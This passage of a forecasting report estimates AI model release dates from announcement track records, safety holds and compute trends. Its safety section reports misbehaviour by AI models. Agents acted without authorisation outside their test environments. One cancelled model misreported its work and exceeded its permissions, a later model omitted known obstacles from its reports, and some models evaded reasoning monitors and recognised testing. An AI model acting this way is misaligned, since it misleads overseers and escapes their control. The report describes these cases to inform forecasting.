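Developers can also release models earlier than they planned internally. GPT-5.2 was reportedly scheduled for late December 2025 but came out on 11 December, at least 10 days early by that account. However, The Verge had reported a few days before the launch that OpenAI was aiming for 9 December, which would make the release two days late. Developers have time to speed up a release that is planned well in advance, but a date leaked in the final week can mostly only slip.

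Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and moved on to Gemini 4. The table omits Gemini 3.5 Pro because Google had not given a public date for it. Including it would add a third cancellation and make the share on time 33%. The table also omits Meta's 2026 delays to Muse models and to developers' access to them, because a delay can't be measured unless the company first published a date. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026.

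These reports are still useful to forecasters, because a leak may be more candid than a public statement when the company didn't choose to release the information. But journalists hear about only some plans, and they probably hear more often about the troubled ones. Adding Behemoth and R2 to the table would double the number of cancellations without adding any of the plans that went smoothly and never leaked.

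### What "in the coming months" has meant

Executives more often give a vague period than a date. Such statements set no deadline for a release to miss, so including them in the main table would require inventing one. The time between the statement and the release can still be measured.

| Developer's words | Date | Model | Days until general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "early next year" | 6 Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 64 |
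| "shortly after" o3-mini | 20 Dec 2024 | o3 | 117 |
| "weeks" | 12 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 15 |
| "months" | 12 Feb 2025 | GPT-5 | 176 |
| "in the coming months" | 31 Mar 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | 127 |
| "a couple of weeks" | 4 Apr 2025 | o3 | 12 |
| "a few months" | 4 Apr 2025 | GPT-5 | 125 |

Models arrived about two weeks after Altman spoke of weeks, and four to six months after he spoke of months. These are only a few statements, almost all by one person, and two of the three that mention months concern the same model. They still suggest that "months" from OpenAI shouldn't be read as two or three. If OpenAI announced a model for "the coming months" on 1 September 2027, a wait of 127 days would end on 6 January 2028, and a forecast that the model would arrive in 2027 would be wrong by six days.

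The promised timing for o3 was the least reliable. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, when Altman had said it would, but on 12 February he announced that o3 would not come out as a separate model. He reversed that decision on 4 April, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. A forecaster keeping records in March would have marked o3 as cancelled, so forecasts should give some cancelled models a small probability of release.

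xAI's statements in 2026 are harder still to score. In late July Musk put Grok 4.7 a few weeks after Grok 4.6, with no date. In November he planned what IBTimes UK quotes as a "soft rollout to Bot users" of Grok 4.8, without explaining who would be eligible. That could be a general release or a restricted one, depending on whether anyone could sign up.

According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk had also said on 28 June that the company would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. That would have meant four models from July to October. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, so the version numbers from 4.5 onwards allow for at most three, even if xAI trained all of them from scratch. The company was therefore already behind before the year-end deadline. The table omits this promise because it doesn't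 concern a particular model.

### Earlier research on late software

Marketing researchers and economists have studied the same behaviour in the software industry, where products announced but not delivered on time are called "vaporware". *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examined 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 and found that 47% arrived more than three months late.

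None of the eight released models in the table was that late. If each had faced the 47% risk, the chance of this happening would be about 0.6%. But three of the eight promises gave six weeks' notice or less, and a release due that soon is unlikely to slip by three months, so the result doesn't show that AI developers are better at keeping dates. The comparison also leaves out models that haven't been released. Counting the two cancellations and Grok 5, three of the 11 promises (27%) failed by more than three months. Using Epoch AI's later date for Grok 3, it would be four of 11 (36%).

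A broader Standish Group survey of 8,000 American software projects in 1995 found that only 16% finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. Developers cancelled more than 30%. The survey included many projects that no customer had heard about. Companies probably announce the projects they feel surest of, so announced models should do somewhat better.

Bayus and colleagues argued that a company may announce a date it doesn't expect to meet, because a rival who believes the announcement may give up on a competing product. In *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware*, Ofek and Turut (2013) weighed this motive against another, which is that an early announcement can build demand, since customers who know what is coming may wait for it. In their model, an established company chooses whether to announce, and a possible competitor then decides how much to spend on research.

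The established company's best choice depends partly on how well it can predict the market. If it predicts well, a competitor can infer from its announcement that the market is worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* finds that such a company should stay silent when early publicity would add little demand, and announce its plans truthfully when publicity would add a lot. Honesty can therefore be in the company's interest even if nobody punishes bluffing.

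Some AI announcements fit the demand motive. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would soon overtake Claude Opus 5.5, which gave customers who believed him a reason not to switch to Anthropic. But he may simply have been optimistic, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Deterrence seems less plausible at the frontier, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already building competing models and had more reason to speed up than to leave the market.

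A promise is more credible when breaking it would hurt the company that made it. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats early announcements as "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make and not binding. They can still be informative if the company has a reputation to protect, because customers who have been misled will trust its next announcement less. This supports keeping a separate track record for each developer. It also suggests that a company whose dates already have little credibility has less to lose by announcing another optimistic one.

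Investors can also penalize missed dates. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed a product's introduction date and found that announcing the delay reduced their market value by 5.25% on average. SpaceX went public in 2026, so a missed date for Grok 5 can now lower its share price. That could make Musk more careful about the dates he gives, or make the company slower to admit a delay.

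### From past slips to dates in 2027 and 2028

If a developer promises on 1 January 2027 to release a model by the end of that year, a delay of 48 days, the same as Grok 3's, would put the release on 17 February 2028. If the delay instead scales with the 364 days' notice, Grok 3's slip ratio of 0.26 would put the release on 4 April, and a ratio of 0.40 would put it on 25 May.

Across the eight released models, how far ahead a date was promised is almost uncorrelated with how much it slipped (about −0.05). This doesn't support the slip ratio's assumption that a promise made twice as far ahead will slip by twice as much. Errors did grow with more notice, but in both directions. The three models promised at most 42 days ahead were released zero to five days late, while the five promised at least 74 days ahead ranged from 57 days early to 74 days late.

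For a distant date, it is better to widen the forecast and estimate the chance of cancellation separately. No promise in the table was made more than 194 days ahead, so the table offers no evidence on how wide the forecast should be for a model promised two years ahead. Two of the 11 cases were cancellations, so 10% to 20% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a promised model never appears under its name. A longer wait gives the company more time to change its plans or its naming scheme.

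### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI has published two dates much further ahead than any in the table. In October 2025 Altman said the company had set internal goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the 2026 goal, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If so, OpenAI met the goal 24 days before the end of the month, after 337 days' notice. But the company chose the goal, the definition and the test. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, because directed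 work allows for some intervention, but a stricter definition of "automated" could have given a different result.

Both goals describe what a system should be able to do for OpenAI's own researchers, so OpenAI could meet them through internal use alone, without a general release. It could reach the 2028 goal with a model it never sells, or by giving an existing model better tools and far more chips. It could also release GPT-7 in 2027 and still miss the goal, if the model needed people to direct its research.

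The March 2028 date is therefore a poor guide to when the public will get a new model, even if OpenAI meets it exactly. If a new model achieves the goal on 31 March and OpenAI then prepares it for the public, general release would fall on 23 April after a wait of 23 days, or on 27 October after a wait of 210 days, about as long as GPT-4's.

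## Models held back, cancelled or released to a few for safety reasons

A developer can finish a model and still decide that it is too dangerous to release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made such decisions about their most capable models. Between them, they delayed some releases and let only selected organisations use certain models or abilities. One of them also cancelled a model, so users had to wait for its successor.

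A delay makes a forecast of a model's release wrong only if it pushes the release past the forecast's deadline, but a cancellation or a restricted release can make the forecast wrong whatever the deadline.

| Case in 2026 | Delay | Cancellation | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 40 to 69 days until the public got a similar model | No | Partner organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Unknown, roughly 41 days at most | No | Advanced cybersecurity work only |
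| OpenAI's training pauses, summer and September | 14 and 11 days of training | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None to measure | Yes, with a successor 50 days later | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | None known | No | Tighter default limits on cybersecurity help |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to partner organisations. It first released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June.

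This was a restriction for Mythos Preview itself, which Anthropic never opened to the public, so a forecast of its general release would have failed. It was only a delay for Mythos-class models as a group, because the public got one by the end of June, as a forecast could have correctly predicted.

Anthropic has kept the two levels of access since then, but it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, so the public no longer had to wait. A restricted release can therefore become a permanent product for specialists without delaying the general release.

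### The hold on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for measuring dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they require. Its two main thresholds are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
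- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go more slowly until the right safeguards were in place. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, called this the first time an AI company had publicly said it was slowing a model's development over cybersecurity.

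By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", but that the safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the hold.

The actual delay to Astra may differ from those 27 days. OpenAI had not promised a date for the model, so the delay can't be measured against one, and some work on it continued throughout. An earlier two-week training pause also covered part of Astra's training. If the two periods did not overlap and each stopped all progress, the total delay would be 41 days, but the true figure is probably lower.

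When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, it also initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A forecaster who correctly predicted the September release could therefore still have been wrong about which of the model's abilities the public would get.

### The training pauses

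OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its AI agents acted without authorisation on systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing while the largest planned runs remained on hold. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) added that many of the research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were also still paused.

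OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, six days before it released GPT-6 Astra. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause could not have delayed that release. It could only delay a later model, possibly months afterwards, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that delay from one with other causes.

The September pause was shorter, at 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. But the company did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Forecasters who relied on public statements would have thought for those 22 days that training was still paused, and might have predicted release dates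 that were too late.

Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, according to its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It's unclear whether this delayed any release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was days or weeks from launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help.

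Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short because it did not always tell users accurately what it had done and sometimes went beyond the work it had permission to do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety involves "a trade-off". A model trained to stay strictly within its permissions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Because correcting one fault can make another worse, it is hard to predict how long a repair will take.

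The cancellation applied only to the larger model. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference the next day, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* notes. A forecast that "GPT-6.1" would appear by the end of October could therefore count as correct, although the public never got the frontier model.

How long users waited for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, depends on the starting point:

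| Counted from | Days until GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | 50 |
| Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 1 to 31 October | 17 to 47 |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 75 |

The best estimate of how long the cancellation delayed users is 17 to 47 days, measured from the planned release. The usual pace of releases implies a similar delay. Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a new decimal version every 56 days on average, so a gap of 75 days was 19 days longer than normal. If GPT-6.2 Astra was largely a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancellation amounted to a short delay and a change of name.

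On the day OpenAI cancelled the release in September, a spokesperson said that more models would be released soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The statement gave no date and did not mention GPT-6.2 Astra, so people outside OpenAI could not have known that Astra would be released as soon as 17 November. Rumours about its timing are therefore best treated as unconfirmed, and its release cannot be scored as early or late against them.

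The release of GPT-6.2 Astra also makes OpenAI's standard harder to infer. According to the model's system card, quoted by thezvi, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have been less severe. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions. An outsider could not have predicted whether OpenAI would release a new model just from seeing that it had become worse on such a test.

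GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws, succeeding in 53.5% of attempts on one internal test, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on higher-risk requests, which let it release the model to the public. It acknowledged that these limits made the new model less useful than the old one for permitted cybersecurity work.

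### Which rules bind the developers

The same policies could delay models in 2027 to 2029, but they differ in how firmly they commit the companies.

| Rule or statement | What it commits the developer to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Binding company policy, which OpenAI applies and can change |
| OpenAI's statements on pacing | Slowing down if safeguards fall behind | Intention |
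| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | No general pledge to pause | The earlier pause pledge no longer applies |
| Calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | No release date or maximum speed | Mostly intention |

The Critical threshold is the firmest of these because it has a written test and a consequence. OpenAI can still release a Critical model once it decides that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it also decides whether a model is Critical. In August, the company said it would revise the framework. A forecaster can therefore expect some extra work after a model crosses a threshold, but can't calculate how long it will take.

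The first model to cross a safety threshold is probably delayed the longest. OpenAI had to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring before it could release GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but OpenAI announced no comparable hold, presumably because much of this protection was already in place.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached only the High level, below Critical, in biology and chemistry, and in the ability to help improve AI systems. If a later model reached Critical in both areas and each caused a new 27-day hold, two consecutive holds would total 54 days. But protections against computer attacks won't necessarily work for biology, so those holds could be much longer.

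OpenAI also has rules that slow its work slightly without visibly holding back a model. Automated monitors check what its most capable models do during training. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If a training stage consisted entirely of running these models and OpenAI had no spare chips, 60 days of work would take 72. The real effect should be smaller, because training also involves other work and OpenAI can buy more chips.

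OpenAI's broader statements are less useful to forecasters. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting that "confidence in safety" would increasingly set the pace of AI progress. He did not say how much confidence would be enough or how long OpenAI would wait for it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may rarely have such a lead, since leading models have recently held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The company can still choose to pause, as it did with some training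 in August, but forecasters can no longer rely on the pledge to predict when it will.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. ANI reported that both companies committed to embedding outside evaluators. His other proposals, for coordination across the industry and between countries, depended on other companies and governments. According to Reporter.gr, OpenAI and Anthropic also said they would limit the pace of their internal development, but this is hard to check from outside. SmarterX reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement in favour of slowing down, though employees do not set release dates.

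The calls had no obvious effect on releases that autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Both companies might have released more without the calls, but two months is too little time to tell.

### Whether holds will get longer

The 2026 cases mostly support the view that safety holds delay models by weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the public waited less than ten weeks for a model like Mythos Preview. In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed its open-weight model for safety reasons, by less than four weeks.

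Delays of this length hardly affect a forecast that is uncertain by years. For example, the forecast for GPT-7 based on past intervals has quartiles almost three years apart, and a 50-day hold would move its median date only from 11 February to 1 April 2028.

Competition may also keep holds short. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis before OpenAI had released a successor, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led that index by 65 points to 62 even after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that holds a model back much longer than its rivals do risks losing customers, and the public may get equally capable models from another company.

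The argument that models will be held back for longer depends more on recent safety test results than on the length of past delays. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to detect unsafe plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evasion in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If this continues, good test results will be weaker evidence that a model is safe. A developer that keeps its standards will then need other evidence, and nobody knows how long that would take to produce.

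But the same models could speed up safety work. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so protection could improve as models become more capable. But OpenAI has an interest in releasing its models, and outside checks are still limited. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs.

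The record so far doesn't show holds getting longer. OpenAI's September training pause was three days shorter than the summer one, and its second Critical model had no announced hold. GPT-6.1 Astra was a more serious case because OpenAI gave up the release entirely, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes as rare for a major developer. But all of these cases fall within one year and ended in a release of some kind, so we can't tell from them how long a hold would last if a developer found a problem it did not know how to fix.

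The table applies different holds to a hypothetical model that would otherwise reach the public on 1 December 2027.

| Assumption | General release | In 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 1 December 2027 | Yes |
| 27 days, as between the announced hold and GPT-6 Astra's release | 28 December 2027 | Yes |
| Twice as long | 24 January 2028 | No |
| Four times as long | 18 March 2028 | No |
| Restricted release first, for as long as Mythos Preview | 10 January to 8 February 2028 | No |
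| Cancellation, with the same wait for a successor as after GPT-6.1 Astra | 18 December 2027 to 17 January 2028 | Perhaps, under another name |

Growth in the length of the holds would affect release dates more by 2029. If holds lasted 27 days in 2026 and doubled in length every year, they would last 216 days in 2029. A model otherwise due on 1 June 2029 would then come out on 3 January 2030, compared with 28 June 2029 if holds stayed at 27 days.

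Holds could also add up. If five versions in a row each faced a 27-day hold, and work on each could start only after the previous release, the fifth would be 135 days late. Developers normally work on several models at once, so the total delay should be smaller. But OpenAI's August hold on its largest run shows that a safety decision can delay later models as well as the next one.

Forecasts for a named model need a separate adjustment for the chance that it is cancelled for safety reasons. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released nine numbered flagship versions and cancelled one for safety reasons, a base rate of 10%. Counting only the three Astra models raises the rate to 33%, but that is very little evidence. If a named model would otherwise have an 80% chance of release by the end of 2028, a 10% risk of cancellation lowers that to 72%, and a 33% risk lowers it to about 54%. The chance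 that OpenAI releases some new frontier model by then would fall much less, because a successor could arrive within weeks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

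## Forecasting a release date from computing power

Forecasters can estimate a release date from when some company will have enough computing power to train a model of a given size, although the company can hold the model back after training it. The method suits forecasts that set a compute threshold, such as the RAND question about a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It is much less useful for a named model such as GPT-7, because a company can give that name to a model of any size.

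### The formula

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Chips never reach their peak speed for a whole training run, partly because they have to wait for data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes, based on past runs, that they achieve 20% to 60% of that speed.

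For example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 1 site had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. They would take 73 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

If the training compute of the largest models grows by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a target is:

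years to target = ln(target ÷ current) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With growth of 5 times a year, a target 25 times the current level is two years away.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and lists the training run for Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, as the largest known.

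Metaculus forecasters have also tried to predict when a model will use 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach this target 3.7 years after Grok 4's release (ln 400 / ln 5 = 5.99 / 1.61), on 30 March 2029. The table gives the dates for this target and two lower ones at several growth rates.

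| Growth per year | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | November 2025 | March 2027 | November 2028 |
| 5 times | December 2025 | May 2027 | March 2029 |
| 4 times | January 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| 3 times | February 2026 | March 2028 | December 2030 |
| 2.5 times | April 2026 | October 2028 | January 2032 |

The growth rate matters more the further away the target is. The date for 10²⁷ FLOP differs by less than five months between the top and bottom rows, while the date for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP differs by more than three years.

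An error in the starting estimate matters less. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, every date in the row for 5 times growth is 157 days later. In the row for 2.5 times growth, every date is 276 days later, because slower growth takes longer to make up the difference.

Epoch AI dates models by publication, so these estimated release dates already allow for the usual wait after training. An unusually long safety hold would delay the release further.

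### Which growth rate to use

Two other trends from Epoch AI support growth of about 5 times a year. Training costs grow about 3.5 times a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives growth in training computing power of about 5.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that such growth can probably continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from the trend are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

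Chip supply is a reason to expect the largest training run to grow more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only about 2.5 times a year. If the largest training run grows by 5 times a year, its share of that supply has to double every year. By March 2029 it would need about 13 times Grok 4's share, or somewhat less if the run lasted longer.

A leading developer has room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, counting research and customers' use as well as training. But if that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about three years. Growth of 5 times a year therefore looks possible for a while but hard to sustain into the 2030s.

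Training runs probably can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to make up for the lost time.

If these improvements make a day of training g times as productive each year, the best length for a run is 1 ÷ ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

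If training runs stop getting longer, total growth falls from 5 times a year to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 times. If that slowdown happens in May 2027, the date for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP moves from March to late September 2029. The slowdown could be larger, because Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs. Removing that third leaves growth of about 2.9 times a year, close to the table's row for 3 times. Developers could avoid some of the slowdown by using more chips, at one site or several.

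### What the crowd on Metaculus expected

As of November 2025, the 21 Metaculus forecasters' median release date for this model was 31 May 2029, two months later than the formula gives if computing power grows by a factor of 5 a year. The formula gives the Metaculus date if computing power grows by a factor of about 4.7 a year, starting from Grok 4.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters may have used Epoch AI's trend. Their forecast also barely changed, with a median of 22 May 2029 in an August 2025 copy of the Metaculus page.

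The same crowd's forecasts for larger models are harder to defend. A list beside H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) gives median forecasts of June 2032 for a model with a million times GPT-4's compute and March 2034 for one with 100 million times. The hundredfold increase from 10,000 times GPT-4's compute to a million times takes about three years, which implies that compute grows 4.5 times a year. The next hundredfold increase takes only 21 months, which implies growth of about 14 times a year.

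Two dates on the list are also inconsistent. A separate group of 11 forecasters gave April 2032 as the median date for a model with a million times GPT-4's compute that anyone could download. That is two months before the June 2032 date for the first release of any kind, even though a downloadable model would count as a release. With so few forecasters, the medians on this page are best treated as rough opinions.

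### Whether enough chips could exist

The formula assumes that growth continues. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 9.6 million chips if it lasted 120 days and the chips achieved 40% of a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about 2.5 times that of an H100 at 8-bit precision. Each chip would perform about 2.1 × 10²² operations over the run.

An existing site provides an estimate of power use. Epoch AI puts the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts. That is about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, or about 1.6 kilowatts for each of the faster chips.

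| Length of run | Share of peak speed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 20% | 19.3 million | 31 gigawatts |
| 120 days | 40% | 9.6 million | 15 gigawatts |
| 120 days | 60% | 6.4 million | 10 gigawatts |
| 270 days | 40% | 4.3 million | 7 gigawatts |

In November 2026 the largest operating site by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1.04 gigawatts. The 120-day run at 40% of peak speed would need 15 times as much power, and nearly seven times the 2.26 gigawatts planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, while training at 16-bit precision would roughly double the number of chips needed.

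For comparison, the world's AI data centres had about 11 gigawatts of power in 2024, and Epoch AI expects roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030. A company with 15% of that would have just enough for the 120-day run if it stopped serving customers and running experiments for four months. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving customers each take about a third of AI power today. If that split continued, a company would need about 46 gigawatts in total to do the run without disrupting its other work. A nine-month run would need less than half as much power.

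The growth of individual sites gives another estimate of the date. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The run needs the equivalent of about 24 million H100s. If the record kept doubling at this pace from Colossus 2, a single site would reach that level in March 2029, and a 120-day run would end in July. But planned sites are behind this pace. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 5.9 million if the doubling continued. If the record instead doubled every seven months from Hyperion, training would end in about December 2029. Construction delays would make the date later still.

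A developer could get there sooner by training across several connected sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considers this kind of training and concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing.

Moving data between so many chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the target. Beyond that size, the chips spend a growing share of their time moving data. Running the same chips for nine months would triple the total to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still below the target. The 2029 date therefore depends on more chips and on either better connections between them or better training methods.

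### How many models will pass a threshold

A forecaster may also want to know how many models will exceed a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate this by projecting the world's total AI compute and dividing it among models:

1. They assume that the compute in use for all AI work grows by about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-times forecast based on chip supply, which counts for three quarters, and the 6.3-times growth in known models' training compute from 2017 to 2023.
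2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
3. They draw the largest model's share of that year's training compute at random, mostly between 5% and 50%.
4. They sort models into bands by size, each covering a factor of ten, counting down from the largest. The top band gets about 90% of the training compute, the next about 9%, and so on.
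5. They draw model sizes at random within each band until the band's compute runs out, and then count the models above the threshold.

They repeat this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares, and report the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

The number of models above a compute threshold depends strongly on the largest model's share of total training compute. Suppose that developers use 10²⁸ FLOP for training in one year, and that model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band. About 8 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP if the largest takes 50% of the total, about 15 if it takes 20%, and about 32 if it takes 5%.

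The table shows the cumulative forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) |

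The median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises by 34 during 2028, or about one every 11 days. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays much steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 a year.

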